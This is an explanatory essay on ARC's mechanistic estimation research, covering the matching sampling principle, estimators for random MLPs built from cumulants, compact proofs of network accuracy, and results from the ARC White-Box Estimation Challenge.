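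The same thing happened to the Lipschitz bounds on whole transformers. Errors of size 0.001, 10,000 of them, add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason. They suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. That gives up the guarantee, as learning mechanics does, but the prediction would still be about one particular network.

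### Estimating from the weights instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has made this suggestion the centre of its own research. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. If the outputs have variance V, the mean squared error after N runs is V/N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that understanding can always do at least as well:

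- An algorithm receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is about as long as the weights themselves.
- It has as much computing time as N runs of the network would take.
- Its estimate of the average output has a mean squared error of at most V/N.
- It has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the structure of the network instead of generalising from a sample.

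ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs and outputs either 0 or 1. A rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0.5, and the first 100 inputs tried all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep the average of 0.5 for the other 900, because the analysis has found no reason to expect them to be like the first 100. This gives an overall average of 0.55.

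The explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, the full principle adds another input, chosen at random, that varies the question, and the same explanation has to work for every variation.

The possible gain is greatest for rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10¹⁸, and sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability with a few million runs and multiply them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for use, in which developers would record structure as training adds it to a model, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure that no test has ever produced, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

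### What works for random networks

So far the successes concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The algorithm takes the weights of a specific MLP and estimates its average outputs over inputs that follow a bell curve, without running the network. Theories of infinitely wide networks usually average over all possible random weights instead.

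Suppose a unit's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the unit replaces negative sums with zero. Its average output is then

σ × φ(μ/σ) + μ × Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.399 at once, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically miss by about 0.006. In the first layer the sums follow a bell curve exactly. In later layers they only approximately do, so the algorithm also passes on corrections from layer to layer. It tracks means, then covariances between pairs of units, then statistics of three or more units that measure the departure from a bell curve. These statistics are called cumulants.

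Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the best version of their estimator reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ordinary ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero. At a width of 256 and with equal computation, the estimator's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

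The mechanistic estimate also did well on rare events. A budget equal to 5,695 samples is far too small to estimate a probability of one in 570,000 by sampling. For events that rare, the mechanistic estimate had a typical relative error below 30 per cent.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. None of these problems has learned parameters, so the estimator needs no explanation. The principle's central claim, that a good explanation makes up for the structure training adds, therefore remains largely untested. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training was slightly less efficient than with ordinary sampling. They suggest this may be because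 their guarantees cover random weights but not partly trained ones. ARC has also published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights, and describes them in its subtitle as "uninterpreted".

A stronger version of the conjecture was disproved in December 2026. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had hoped that mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. They found estimators that do so for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim and proved that the counterexample is valid. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling.

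### The estimation challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Contestants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random network and estimate the average outputs of its last layer within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

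The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), describes in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* a new mechanistic estimator that had 77 per cent less error than ARC's third-order method, but still eight times the error of sampling with carefully spaced inputs. Another contestant, trim_qewas (2026), calculated in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* that even a method with perfect means and covariances at every layer would have come only about fifth. Adding an analytic estimate to a sampling one reduced the error 4.2-fold at first, but the benefit disappeared with 64 times as many samples. More samples reduce the error of sampling but not that of an analytic formula of fixed order.

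For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give mechanistic methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error, relative to the variance of the outputs, is at most a constant times

(depth / width)^K

where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Depth divided by width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so with K = 3 this limit falls 512-fold. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, reported from around tenth place in September that analytic methods were now beating sampling by a factor of about 200. The conjecture had pointed in the right direction, which is more than most generalisation bounds manage when someone changes a network's shape.

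The principle concerns the best possible estimator, so neither phase settles it by showing the best one that contestants found. But the first phase shows that access to every weight is not enough to beat sampling, which requires no understanding of the network. It is also unclear how far these results apply to networks in use. trim_qewas found that random networks without offsets, like those in the contest, are unusually hard cases. Adding a modest offset to each unit made the analytic error about six times smaller. But training adds structure that no current method handles.

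### Whether a short proof measures understanding

The two lines of work suggest measuring understanding by how tight a bound someone can prove with a short calculation. A loose bound takes little computation to prove, and brute force can produce a tight one given enough computing power, but getting a tight bound from a short calculation requires knowing something about the network. The matching sampling principle makes the same kind of comparison for estimates instead of bounds. According to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle might even provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

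One objection is that a reader can follow a short proof without learning how the network works. The proof that certified 95.3 per cent is an example. Its step from whole sequences to combinations of three numbers follows mostly from the architecture, and a computer then checks the combinations one by one. A reader could verify all of it without noticing that the network attends to the largest number. The proofs that rely on this fact certify much less.

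The bound also depends on the prover's skill. In one set of short proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified the route by which the last number directly affects the answer. With the same simplification, they could certify 63 per cent using one method of limiting the leftover error, but almost nothing using a cruder method. A low bound may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a bound.

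Estimates can be opaque as well. 504aldo, whose code the AI model Claude wrote, roughly halved the error by using the fact that part of the fourth-order statistics was nearly proportional to the ordinary covariances, with one fitted multiplier per layer. 504aldo calls the reason for this proportionality an open question. ARC anticipated such cases in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, where it set aside a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding and said it was less interested in fine-tuned constants and opaque code written by language models.

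ARC's idea of understanding may seem strange, because ARC expects explanations of real networks to be as long as the networks themselves and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read the explanations, so people would not need to. Such an explanation could help to certify a network or predict its failures, but an engineer would still not understand why her network works.

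Conversely, an explanation can be good without supporting a proof. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" describes all 151 networks, and it implies that reordering the numbers should make little difference. When the team removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. The explanation therefore succeeds by the interventionist test, yet the short proofs that use it certify an accuracy of about 70 per cent at best. Much of the shortfall comes from small errors that are harmless in practice but that nobody can prove harmless with little computation.

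ARC's estimates avoid that problem by assuming that leftover errors are random unless the explanation gives a reason not to. As a result, an estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation leaves something out. Suppose the three conditions in the example always occur together. The true probability of failure is then one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A valid proof would not have assumed that the conditions were independent, and about three million ordinary test runs would probably have exposed the mistake.
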